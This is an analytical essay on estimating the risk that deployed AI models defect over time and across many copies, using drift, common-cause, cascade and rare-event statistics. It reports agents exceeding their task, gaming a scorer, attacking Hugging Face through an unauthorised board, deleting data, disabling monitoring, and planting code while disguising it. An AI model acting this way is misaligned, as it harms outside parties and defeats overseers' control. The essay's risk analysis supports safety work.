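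The change could start with a rare event, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task that leads the AI to adopt an ambitious long-term goal of its own. The AI would then have a reason to preserve that goal by leaving notes in memory files or shared code that influence later sessions. Such notes could also spread the goal between copies. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives the example of an AI that dislikes how its company handles AI welfare and occasionally writes this into a memory bank that humans can't read. Over many sessions, the notes could turn a passing complaint into a lasting motive. Testers would struggle to reproduce this in advance because they can't simulate months of accumulated memories.

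Drift changes how the risk accumulates over time. Suppose a model has no disposition to defect when it enters service, but acquires one at a rate of 5% a year and, once it has one, defects at a hazard rate of 20% a year. The table compares this model with one that has a fixed 10% chance of having a bad disposition from the start. The rates are again invented.

| Years in use | Fixed 10% chance at the start | Drift at 5% a year | Drift, with a full reset every year |
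|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 24% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 10% | 70% | 13% |

The drifting model is safer at first, but its risk overtakes the other model's within five years and has no upper limit. An audit on the first day could be entirely correct and still be a poor guide to year ten. But drift is also the best reason for short service periods. Restoring the original model every year returns developers to a model they have already tested, rather than a new one. In this example, it cuts the thirty-year risk from 70% to 13%.

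There is little direct evidence for dangerous drift. Redwood's main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread while a model is in use, but the trait was visible to everyone and involved no long-term plan. In its article on countermeasures, Redwood called the risk speculative and said there were no clear examples yet.

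Experiments on goal drift, a milder problem, gave mixed results. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents manage a simulated fund for profit while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over thirty steps, every newer model they tested kept to its goal apart from minor fluctuations. But when these models took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some of the others recognized the right goal but didn't fully pursue it, for instance investing new money correctly while keeping the old holdings. That looks more like carelessness than a new motive. The runs also lasted only dozens of steps, so they don't provide a yearly rate.

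Longer exposure may matter more, but the numerical evidence is weak. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents that learn from experience diverged significantly from their original behaviour after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because real inputs may vary much more or much less than simulated ones. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch in real time because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

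Drift could also make a bad model safer. Menon and colleagues note that deception is currently less dangerous because agents can't hold to a goal over long periods. A model that resists every outside influence would keep any goal more reliably, including a hidden bad one.

Anthropic gives the fullest reply from a developer in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that the model isn't good enough at making and secretly carrying out long-term plans to spread misalignment during use without someone noticing fairly soon. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects that barrier to disappear as models improve. A second reply is that earlier models showed nothing of the kind, so a slightly stronger one probably won't either. Redwood thinks this would be reasonable if each new deployment closely resembled the last, but rising capability is what would make the spread possible. One could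 also argue that an AI that changes by accident won't choose a good moment, so people will catch its early attempts. Redwood answers that an AI with no good opportunity to spread its goals may not try until it has one.

A more hopeful reply comes from *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a forum post by a researcher working with staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. It reports preliminary results in which leading models sometimes continue misaligned behaviour they find in their working context. But it notes that this influence has to travel through memory files, code, messages and summaries, which people could in principle monitor. The researcher doubts that companies will monitor every channel, because of cost and privacy.

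Redwood Research suggests restoring the model to its initial state, periodically deleting its long-term memory, repeating audits during use, and using a copy without access to those memories to watch for bad behaviour. Most current models' weights don't change between sessions, so restoring the weights alone would leave any harmful notes in place. A full reset also has to delete the notes, which removes much of what makes a long-serving assistant useful. Repeated audits avoid that loss, but they need staff who are also needed for the next model's launch.

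## Whether many copies multiply the risk

The calculations so far are for a single AI, but companies run many copies of a model at once. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, and all copies share the same weights. If each copy has its own small chance of defecting, the chance that at least one does can be large.

Suppose each of n copies defects within a year with probability p, and no copy's behaviour affects another's. As with risk over many periods, the chances of getting through without a defection multiply, so

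chance that at least one copy defects = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the chance that at least one of a million copies defects is about 63%. The chance is 0.1% for a thousand copies, 9.5% for a hundred thousand, and over 99.99% for ten million.

The hazard rates of independent copies add up, so running a million copies for a year is as risky as running one copy for a million years. If the total risk over ten years is limited to 10%, a single AI can have a hazard rate of about 1% a year, but each of a million copies can have a rate of only about one in 95 million a year.

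### How many copies there are

In 2024 *Safety Cases* used OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 as an example of a deployed system. Companies also run large numbers of agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments in July 2026, and that many ran for several days.

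The number of people who use an AI service is a poor guide to the number of copies running. Suppose 100 million people each use a chatbot for ten minutes a week. That makes a billion minutes of use, and a week has about ten thousand minutes, so on average only about 100,000 conversations are in progress at once. But a single researcher can start thousands of agents. Total running time, in copy-years, is the useful quantity for adding up risk.

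Copies also differ in what they can access. A copy that suggests recipes has far fewer opportunities to defect than an agent that can use its developer's servers. If 100,000 conversations each carry a hazard of one in a billion a year, and 1,000 internal agents each carry one in 100,000, the agents account for about 99% of the total hazard.

### What copies have in common

The formula assumes that copies defect independently, which is strange because they share the same weights. Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may install three identical sensors so it can keep running if one fails, then lose all three because the same technician miscalibrated them.

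Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, separate the root cause of a failure, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items. Analysts find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, operating staff, procedures or location. Two copies of a model share nearly all of these. For AI, a *shared cause* is a condition that leads many copies to defect together, such as a faulty update to the instructions they all receive.

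The most common way to calculate with shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits each item's failure rate into an independent part and a part that comes from causes common to the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the common part divided by the total. If each copy has a hazard h, then

hazard that at least one copy defects = n(1 − β)h + βh

hazard that all copies defect together = βh

The shared part appears only once in the first line, however many copies there are, because one event triggers all of them. The table applies this to a million copies, each with an annual hazard of one in a million.

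| Share of risk from common causes (β) | At least one copy defects within a year | All copies defect together within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | practically zero |
| 1% | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 59% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 39% | 1 in 2 million |
| 90% | 9.5% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 100% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Dependence between copies lowers the chance that at least one defects and raises the chance that all of them do. Every row averages one defection a year. When β is zero, copies defect one at a time, and most years have none, one or two defections. When β is 100%, no copy defects in 999,999 years out of a million, and every copy defects in the remaining year.

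The relevant column depends on how much damage one copy can do. If a single escaped copy could cause a catastrophe, the danger increases as the copies become more independent. If a catastrophe needs thousands of copies acting together, nearly all the risk comes from shared causes.

For industrial safety equipment, β is usually small. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating it, with about forty questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. According to Rausand, the result is between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the decisions. At such values, the simple formula for independent copies gives nearly the right chance that at least one copy defects. But the checklist was designed for plant hardware, and β is probably much higher for AI copies that share their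 weights and often their instructions.

Sharing weights does not make copies defect at the same moment, though. In Rausand's example, a room becomes humid and every gas detector in it becomes more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart. Similarly, if a latent disposition to defect depends on a chance trigger, copies that share it may defect at different times because each sees different inputs. A strategic AI is more likely to defect in many places at once, because copies that reason in the same way may all recognize the same opening.

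β also has a practical meaning when people catch a copy defecting. It is the probability that the failure they have found belongs to a common-cause event. In this model, if β is 50%, there is an even chance that every other copy is defecting too.

Whether copies fail independently matters when one copy checks another's work. Suppose a harmful action goes through only if both the working copy and the checking copy fail, and each fails on one job in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail on one job in a million. If a tenth of each copy's failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail together, both fail on about one job in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

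The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that either one item fails or all of them do. It can also mislead people about the value of a repair. Suppose β is 50% in the table's example, and developers remove enough of the shared causes to bring it down to 10%. This lowers the total hazard but leaves the independent part unchanged, so the chance of at least one defection stays at about 39%, and the chance that all copies defect together falls by almost nine tenths. Someone who changes β but leaves the total hazard at one in a million will wrongly find that the chance of at least one defection has risen to 59%.

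The model also leaves out that either all the copies have the disposition to defect or none do. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI has this disposition, and that if it does, each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting each year. A randomly chosen copy still has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting in the first year. But the chance that at least one of a million copies defects that year is 0.1%, rather than the 63% it would be if their risks were independent, because there is a 99.9% chance that none of them would ever defect. If the AI does have the disposition, about a thousand copies defect in the first year. So anyone who multiplies a risk by the number of copies needs to know whether the risk is small because copies rarely act on the disposition or because the AI probably doesn't have it.

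### When a failed attempt ends the deployment

*Safety Cases* calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a naive model even for copies that act alone, because developers can see and react to failed attempts. If they catch one copy trying to send its weights outside the company, they will watch all similar copies more closely. Reliability engineers call this negative dependence. Rausand gives the example of two machines that heat or shake each other. When one stops for repair, the other becomes less likely to fail.

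The strictest response, as in the earlier example, is to retire every copy for good after the first clear attempt that people catch. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and people catch it with probability c. The remaining attempts fail without anyone noticing, and the deployment carries on. The chance that a success comes before a catch is

s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + ... = s/(s + c)

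The first term is the chance of success on the first attempt, the second is the chance of success on the second attempt after one unnoticed failure, and so on. If s is 1% and c is 50%, the risk that an attempt eventually succeeds is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%.

This result doesn't depend on the number of copies. More copies only bring the outcome sooner, since it takes about two attempts on average before one succeeds or is caught. At one attempt a year, that takes about two years. With a hundred times as many copies, it takes about a week, but the risk is still 2%. If failures changed nothing, a hundred attempts a year would give a 63% chance of at least one success in the first year.

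This is a strong objection to multiplying by n, and developers can use it to decide what to measure. *Safety Cases* suggests building mock environments in which a test AI pursues the best strategies that a red team can find, and recording how often it succeeds and how often people catch it. The eventual risk depends only on the ratio of successes to catches, so catching twice as many attempts reduces the risk about as much as halving the chance of success.

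| Chance of success per attempt (s) | Chance of a catch per attempt (c) | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |

The last row describes a strategic AI that has waited for good odds. Ending the deployment after a catch does little against it, because it will probably make only one attempt with or without that policy.

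*Safety Cases* also points out that an AI that fails without being caught may learn how the controls work and do better next time. Suppose its chance of success starts at 1% and doubles after every unnoticed failure until it reaches 50%, while its chance of being caught stays at 50% on each attempt. Its chance of eventually succeeding is then about 5%, compared with 2% without learning. Many copies make this worse if one can pass on what it learned to the others, for instance through shared files. To account for learning, the framework allows a test AI a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

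A greater difficulty is that copies may act at the same time, before anyone can respond. *Safety Cases* describes several plans that would need many AI systems. The systems might attack together so that at least one succeeds, or threaten to shut down hospitals and power grids that depend on them. They might also combine their abilities to do something that none could do alone, as people did in the Apollo programme.

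If a hundred copies make separate attempts at once, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and catching the others afterwards may not help. Such waves can account for most of the risk even when they are uncommon. If 90% of events are single attempts as before and 10% are waves of a hundred copies, which people always notice afterwards, the eventual risk rises from 2% to 13%.

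That assumes each copy in the wave has an independent chance of success. If all hundred try the same method against the same defence, they may all fail together, and the wave is then hardly more likely to succeed than one copy. Similarity therefore helps the copies coordinate but limits how much they gain from numbers. They would be more dangerous if they divided the work and tried different methods.

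People also have to recognize the attempts they catch. If they dismiss four out of five as ordinary bugs, the effective value of c falls from 50% to 10%, and the eventual risk rises to 9%. The risk is also 9% if they recognize every caught attempt but end the deployment only one time in five.

Stopping for a while isn't enough either. If developers withdraw the model, patch the hole it used and run it again with s and c unchanged, the 2% risk starts again. After ten such rounds the total is about 18%. *Safety Cases* describes a complete withdrawal that lasts until the safety argument is approved again as a relatively extreme response, and predicts that real responses will be more partial, such as spending more on monitoring.

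Events at OpenAI in July 2026 support that expectation. On 4 July, unauthorised activity by AI agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused a number of evaluations, and replaced the affected system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and a much larger incident began within two days. OpenAI seems to have treated the problem mainly as a security hole to close, and the agents were still willing to misbehave. The episode shows how natural it is to fix the opening and carry on, but it doesn't show what a company would do after an attempted catastrophe, since OpenAI was pausing tests rather than withdrawing a product.

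### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far on how far copies act together comes from OpenAI's testing of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them made contact through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

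Wijk and colleagues, two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days investigating on site at OpenAI. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% of them made contact, and if it launched more, the share was lower. But on 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board that were participating in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The beta-factor model, in which either one copy fails or all do, can't describe this pattern, because the dependence was weak across the whole population but very strong within the group that could communicate.

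Some of the agents' shared behavior didn't need communication. Agents had exchanged messages in a similar way in June, and OpenAI erased those messages on 6 July. Two days later new agents began doing it again, and the one that started the main board didn't know that others had done so before. Many agents also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, but hundreds of copies put great effort into the problem because they had read the same published paper about the test and drawn the same conclusion.

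Despite their number, the agents provided almost no independent check on the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it was willing to do. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all 1,200 stayed silent would have been about one in 170,000. Either every copy's chance was far below 1%, or a shared cause kept them all silent.

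The agents were trying to get a better score. The investigators cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's tasks can't be solved in the required way, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it. That was the main motive for around 60 of the agents, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work.

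So the incident was a case of reward-seeking, not patient defection. No agent had behaved well for years while waiting for an opening, and the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Redwood Research suggests in a footnote that an AI that cares only about its current task may be readier to risk getting caught, because it can't wait for a better moment. A patient AI would probably have acted less openly, and we can't infer from the incident how often such an AI would defect.

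Some agents, though, risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information, and 21 of the 100 in the sample gave helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining. This weakens the comforting argument that copies with separate tasks will compete instead of cooperating. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in working with other agents, which may explain some of this behavior. Their cooperation was also uneven, with duplicated work, false alarms and occasional conflicts.

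The findings are limited in part because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details. The investigators also had more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them about the behaviour of agents that included its own copies. The findings on the size of the incident and the near-universal participation seem fairly secure because they rest on large sets of records. The counts of motives are much less secure because the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

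The agents were also easier to stop because they were alike. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators, probably because an outside process shut them down. The attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### Spread from copy to copy

In the examples with shared causes, many copies respond to the same event. A failure can also spread from one component to another, which engineers call a cascading failure. A well-behaved model can drift into bad behavior while in use, and this is more serious if the drift can spread from one copy to others.

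An AI with a long-term goal benefits when more copies pursue that goal, so Redwood Research thinks such goals are especially likely to spread through the shared notes and code described earlier. *Safety Cases* considers a related danger, in which a hostile input makes one AI send the same input to others. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of infection in simulations, and it can grow exponentially.

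Whether it does depends on one number. Let R be the number of further copies that each affected copy goes on to affect, on average. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and a single case leads to an average of

1/(1 − R)

cases in total, including itself. At R = 0.5 that is two, at R = 0.9 it is ten, and at R = 0.99 it is a hundred. If R is above 1, the number of cases can grow until few unaffected copies remain. At R = 2, one case becomes a million in twenty steps.

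Near R = 1, small changes in how copies communicate have large effects. If a company gives its agents a shared memory and R goes from 0.8 to 1.2, a problem that used to stop after about five copies can now reach most of them. Restricting communication could lower R just as sharply. *Safety Cases* lists other defences, such as quarantining AI systems as soon as some behave badly. Another is to use systems with different weaknesses so that one input doesn't work on all of them, but copies of one model mostly share the same weaknesses.

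These defences work best if affected copies show symptoms quickly. *Safety Cases* warns that the worst case has a long incubation period, in which a copy passes on the problem before anyone can see symptoms. If the problem is a disposition to wait for an opening, the incubation period could last as long as the AI is willing to wait.

The evidence that lasting goals can spread this way is still weak. In the Hugging Face incident, behaviour spread through a shared board, which a later group of agents found after 13 July, adopting methods that earlier agents had left there. This is stronger evidence than Grok's "MechaHitler" episode that copies can recruit one another. But the agents were passing on a project to cheat on a test, and we don't know whether they would have carried any of it into unrelated work.

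Redwood compared AI companies' published assessments earlier in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed misalignment spreading during the deployment of a particular model. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but didn't mention spread, and the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 didn't analyse it either. Redwood noted that even in Anthropic's report, the later sections on overall risk never referred back to the discussion of spread.

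### Sudden cascades

Copies that already have the disposition might also hold back until they see others act. In the 1970s the sociologist Mark Granovetter used this idea to explain riots, and the economist Timur Kuran later applied it to revolutions. Kuran argued that people who hate a regime may pretend to support it because open dissent is dangerous. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before it seems safe enough to join. As the protest grows, it passes more people's thresholds, and a country that looked stable can turn against its government within days.

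Granovetter's classic example has a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they will. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all hundred have acted. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act. The two crowds are almost identical and look equally calm beforehand.

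If AI agents behaved this way, a low rate of visible misbehaviour would be little guide to how many copies would misbehave if others did. People monitoring the rate would get no warning until the cascade had begun. If each agent in Granovetter's first crowd took an hour to notice the one before, the monitors would have about four days to step in, but if each took a second, they would have less than two minutes. Letting agents see one another's work helps them cooperate and can help them check each other, but it also shortens the warning.

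Copies with identical thresholds would give no warning. If every copy waits for five others to defect, nothing happens until five defect by accident, and then all the rest follow at once. Copies of a model work on different tasks with different information, so their thresholds would probably vary. But copies might not need to watch each other, because one that knows the others share its weights could guess their actions from what it would do itself. A public event they all notice could then serve as the signal.

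Nobody has shown that AI agents behave this way. Experiments in which models hid their aims have mostly tested one model at a time, and the thresholds are an analogy with human crowds. The Hugging Face incident hints that agents might. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that knew the attack was outside its task and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The jump from 20% to over 90% participation also looks like a cascade, but the agents had just learned that the attack could work, so it could equally be a hundred separate decisions prompted by that news. The difference matters for defence, because hiding agents from one another would slow a cascade but do much less if they were all reacting to the same news from outside.

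### One model or several

Running several different models makes the copies less alike. Suppose a company could use one model for everything or divide the work among ten, and each model has an independent 10% chance of having the disposition. With one model, there is a 10% chance that all the copies have the disposition and a 90% chance that none do. With ten models, the chance that at least one has it rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten do falls to one in ten billion.

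Real models would be less independent than that, because companies train them on similar data with similar methods. In the July incident, copies of two different models cooperated without apparent difficulty, although both models came from the same developer. Dividing the work among several models is a good choice if one defecting copy can do little harm and another model is likely to report it. If a single copy could do irreversible damage, it is safer to use only the most thoroughly examined model.

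## Whether tests and quiet years can reveal the rate

Relying on the most thoroughly examined model makes sense only if examination can show how likely it is to defect. Every calculation of cumulative risk needs a hazard rate, which for AI has mostly been a guess. But developers have many records of runs in which nothing terrible happened, from which they can statistically estimate an upper limit on the rate.

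### The rule of three

Suppose each of N independent trials has the same chance p of producing some event. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. To find how large p could be before a clean record becomes implausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN). So pN is about −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/N

If an event doesn't occur in N trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 3% after a hundred trials without an event and 0.3% after a thousand. We can't tell from these trials whether the true rate is zero or just under the limit.

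In March 2026 OpenAI released figures from a system that monitors coding agents inside the company. According to IT Brief Australia, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did in a run). No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing for bad behaviour.

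If the total was 30 million runs, the rule of three puts the rate of highest-severity cases below one in ten million. That still allows up to 100 cases in a billion runs, or about seven a year at OpenAI's pace of 30 million runs in five months.

The large number of runs doesn't help limit the hazard of the whole group of copies. If T years pass without an event, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/T events a year for the group, however many copies were running. Five quiet months give a limit of 7.2 events a year. By this rule, it would take 300 quiet years to show that the group's hazard is below 1% a year. One quiet year with 300 copies running limits the hazard per copy to 1% a year, but only if the copies are independent, and a war or a misconfigured server could affect all of them at once.

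The limit also assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches one in ten, 30 million runs count as only 3 million, and the limit rises to one in a million. OpenAI had a partial check on this, because the monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported and found other incidents too. But employees might not notice a competent covert plan, so they wouldn't report it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor's highest level has gone off only in false alarms and synthetic tests. Without a confirmed real case, nobody can say how often the monitor would catch one.

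For a latent disposition to defect, the right number to divide by is usually the number of runs that gave the AI an opening, because most coding runs offer no chance to do anything serious unseen. If only 300 of the 30 million runs offered one, the upper limit on the chance of acting on an opening is 3/300, or 1%. If none did, the record sets no limit on that chance.

A search of Anthropic's old records shows the same problem. Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, so Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. In all four, a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation without internet access. The useful rate would be four divided by the number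 of runs with such an accidental connection, which is presumably much higher than four in 9.2 million because there were far fewer such runs.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with the new model, using simulated tools. It found no cases at the highest severity level, which puts an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on their rate. At the next level down, it found 34 cases for Astra and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, including disabling a monitoring system and deleting cloud data without asking. Hellman would want to count these as near misses, like the Concorde's burst tyres. However, a burst tyre was the first step towards the crash, and it isn't clear that such overreach is a step towards planned defection. OpenAI attributes most of it to eagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions.

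### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Counting only the failures in a test leaves out how likely the model was to fail on the other requests. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply one time in ten thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

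Researchers first measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to that query shows the bad behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query and counting the bad ones. If they care about one specific harmful sentence, they can instead read its probability directly from the model, which takes much less compute.

They then rank the queries by probability. Much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they need to know how high the top probability will be in a larger set. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top one gives a rough idea of the worst in a thousand, and the tenth from the top gives a rough idea of the worst in a hundred. The test probably doesn't include the worst query in 100,000.

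Jones and colleagues estimate it using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in nearly a straight line as the score rises among the highest scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. On that line, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

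Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in a hundred produces the behaviour one time in a million (10^−6), and the worst in a thousand produces it one time in ten thousand (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 would produce the behaviour 0.2% of the time (10^−2.67), and the worst in 100,000 would produce it 1.7% of the time. A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but a set of 100,000 queries would probably contain one that produces it about once in sixty tries.

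The chance of at least one failure in a deployment is then one minus the product of the chances that each query passes without a failure, as with independent copies. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries generated for each. Forecasts made from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten. But some misses were large enough to bring the average error across all settings to a factor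 of about fifty.

Another experiment asked about behavior closer to defection. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases most like a clean record, where no prompt in the test had pushed that chance above one half, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the simpler method by 18. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely. Their largest deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test, while companies handle billions of queries a day.

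Measuring small probabilities by direct sampling takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten thousand, 500 samples will contain none about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), describes a way to get a usable estimate from 500 samples. The method is to make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, sample from it, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each of those answers. If a fifth of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in ten thousand. On the paper's benchmarks, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

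Another ICML paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyses the forecasting method and shows that it usually predicts somewhat too many failures. This is the safer error, and it fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts were too low. But the forecast can be too low when the test misses a rare kind of query on which the model fails very often. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, and its ten worst scores then come from ordinary queries whose trend is unrelated to the real danger. A deployment of a million queries would contain about a hundred of the rare queries. The paper proposes an extra training objective to make failures easier to forecast, which worked in two small experiments, a password game and a simple grid world.

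Tests of a strategic AI lack the kind of query on which it would defect. If the AI waits for a green flag, meaning proof that it is in real use, it has practically no chance of defecting on any query without one. Its ten worst scores would then show only how often it makes ordinary mistakes. Forecasting therefore suits an AI whose triggers come up by chance, like the coding assistant that defects on 1% of inputs. Importance sampling, the technique behind Angell and colleagues' method, doesn't solve the problem of missing queries, because someone still has to choose which queries to test.

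### What quiet years change

Years of good behaviour should make people less suspicious of a model, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. This example is again an illustration. There is a 50% chance that an AI has a latent disposition to defect, and if it does, its hazard is 5% a year. An AI without the disposition stays quiet for twenty years with certainty. One with it does so with probability e^(−0.05 × 20), or 37%. After twenty quiet years, the chance that the AI has the disposition is therefore

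0.5 × 0.37/(0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) = 27%

The average hazard is this probability multiplied by 5%.

| Quiet years | Chance that the AI has the disposition | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% a year |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% a year |
| 20 | 27% | 1.3% a year |
| 50 | 7.6% | 0.4% a year |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.03% a year |

The average hazard almost halves in twenty years even though the AI has not changed. On a graph, this could look like a real decline, such as better safeguards would produce. In the same way, differences in difficulty between tasks were alone enough to make failures seem rarer as tasks went on.

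The lower figure is correct as a forecast, because among many AIs with the same prior and the same record, 27% would have the disposition to defect. It becomes a mistake when people use the fall to justify taking more risk. If the company trusts the AI more after twenty years and gives it twice as many opportunities to defect, the hazard in the bad case rises to 10% a year and the average to 2.7%, slightly higher than on the first day.

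A disposition with a low hazard is much harder to rule out. If the hazard is 1% a year instead of 5%, twenty quiet years lower the probability that the AI has the disposition only to 45%. That probability falls below 1% after about 92 quiet years if the hazard is 5% a year, and after about 460 if it is 1%.

This assumes that openings kept arising at the usual rate. If none arose in those twenty years, an AI with the disposition was as certain to stay quiet as one without it, so the probability remains 50%. More years without openings would not change it either.

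In practice, people may not know whether there were any openings. If they think it equally likely that openings arose as usual or that there were none, twenty quiet years lower the probability to 41%, and no number of quiet years can lower it below a third. Logs of misconfigured servers and lapses in monitoring could help show whether there were openings, though an engineer's idea of an opening may differ from the AI's. If the AI acts only when its chance of success exceeds 60%, quiet years in which that chance never passed 40% are no evidence of whether it would defect.

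### Creating openings on purpose

Testers can create opportunities to defect instead of waiting for them to arise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this partly by accident in July 2026. It gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the open internet so they could download tools. To measure their full abilities, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

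The rate varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them, which by the rule of three still allows a rate of up to about 7%.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to sneak malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

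The figure of 10 in 122 is not a hazard rate for ordinary use. The 19 actions came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left, so the runs weren't independent. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of bounds but didn't specify how agents could use the internet.

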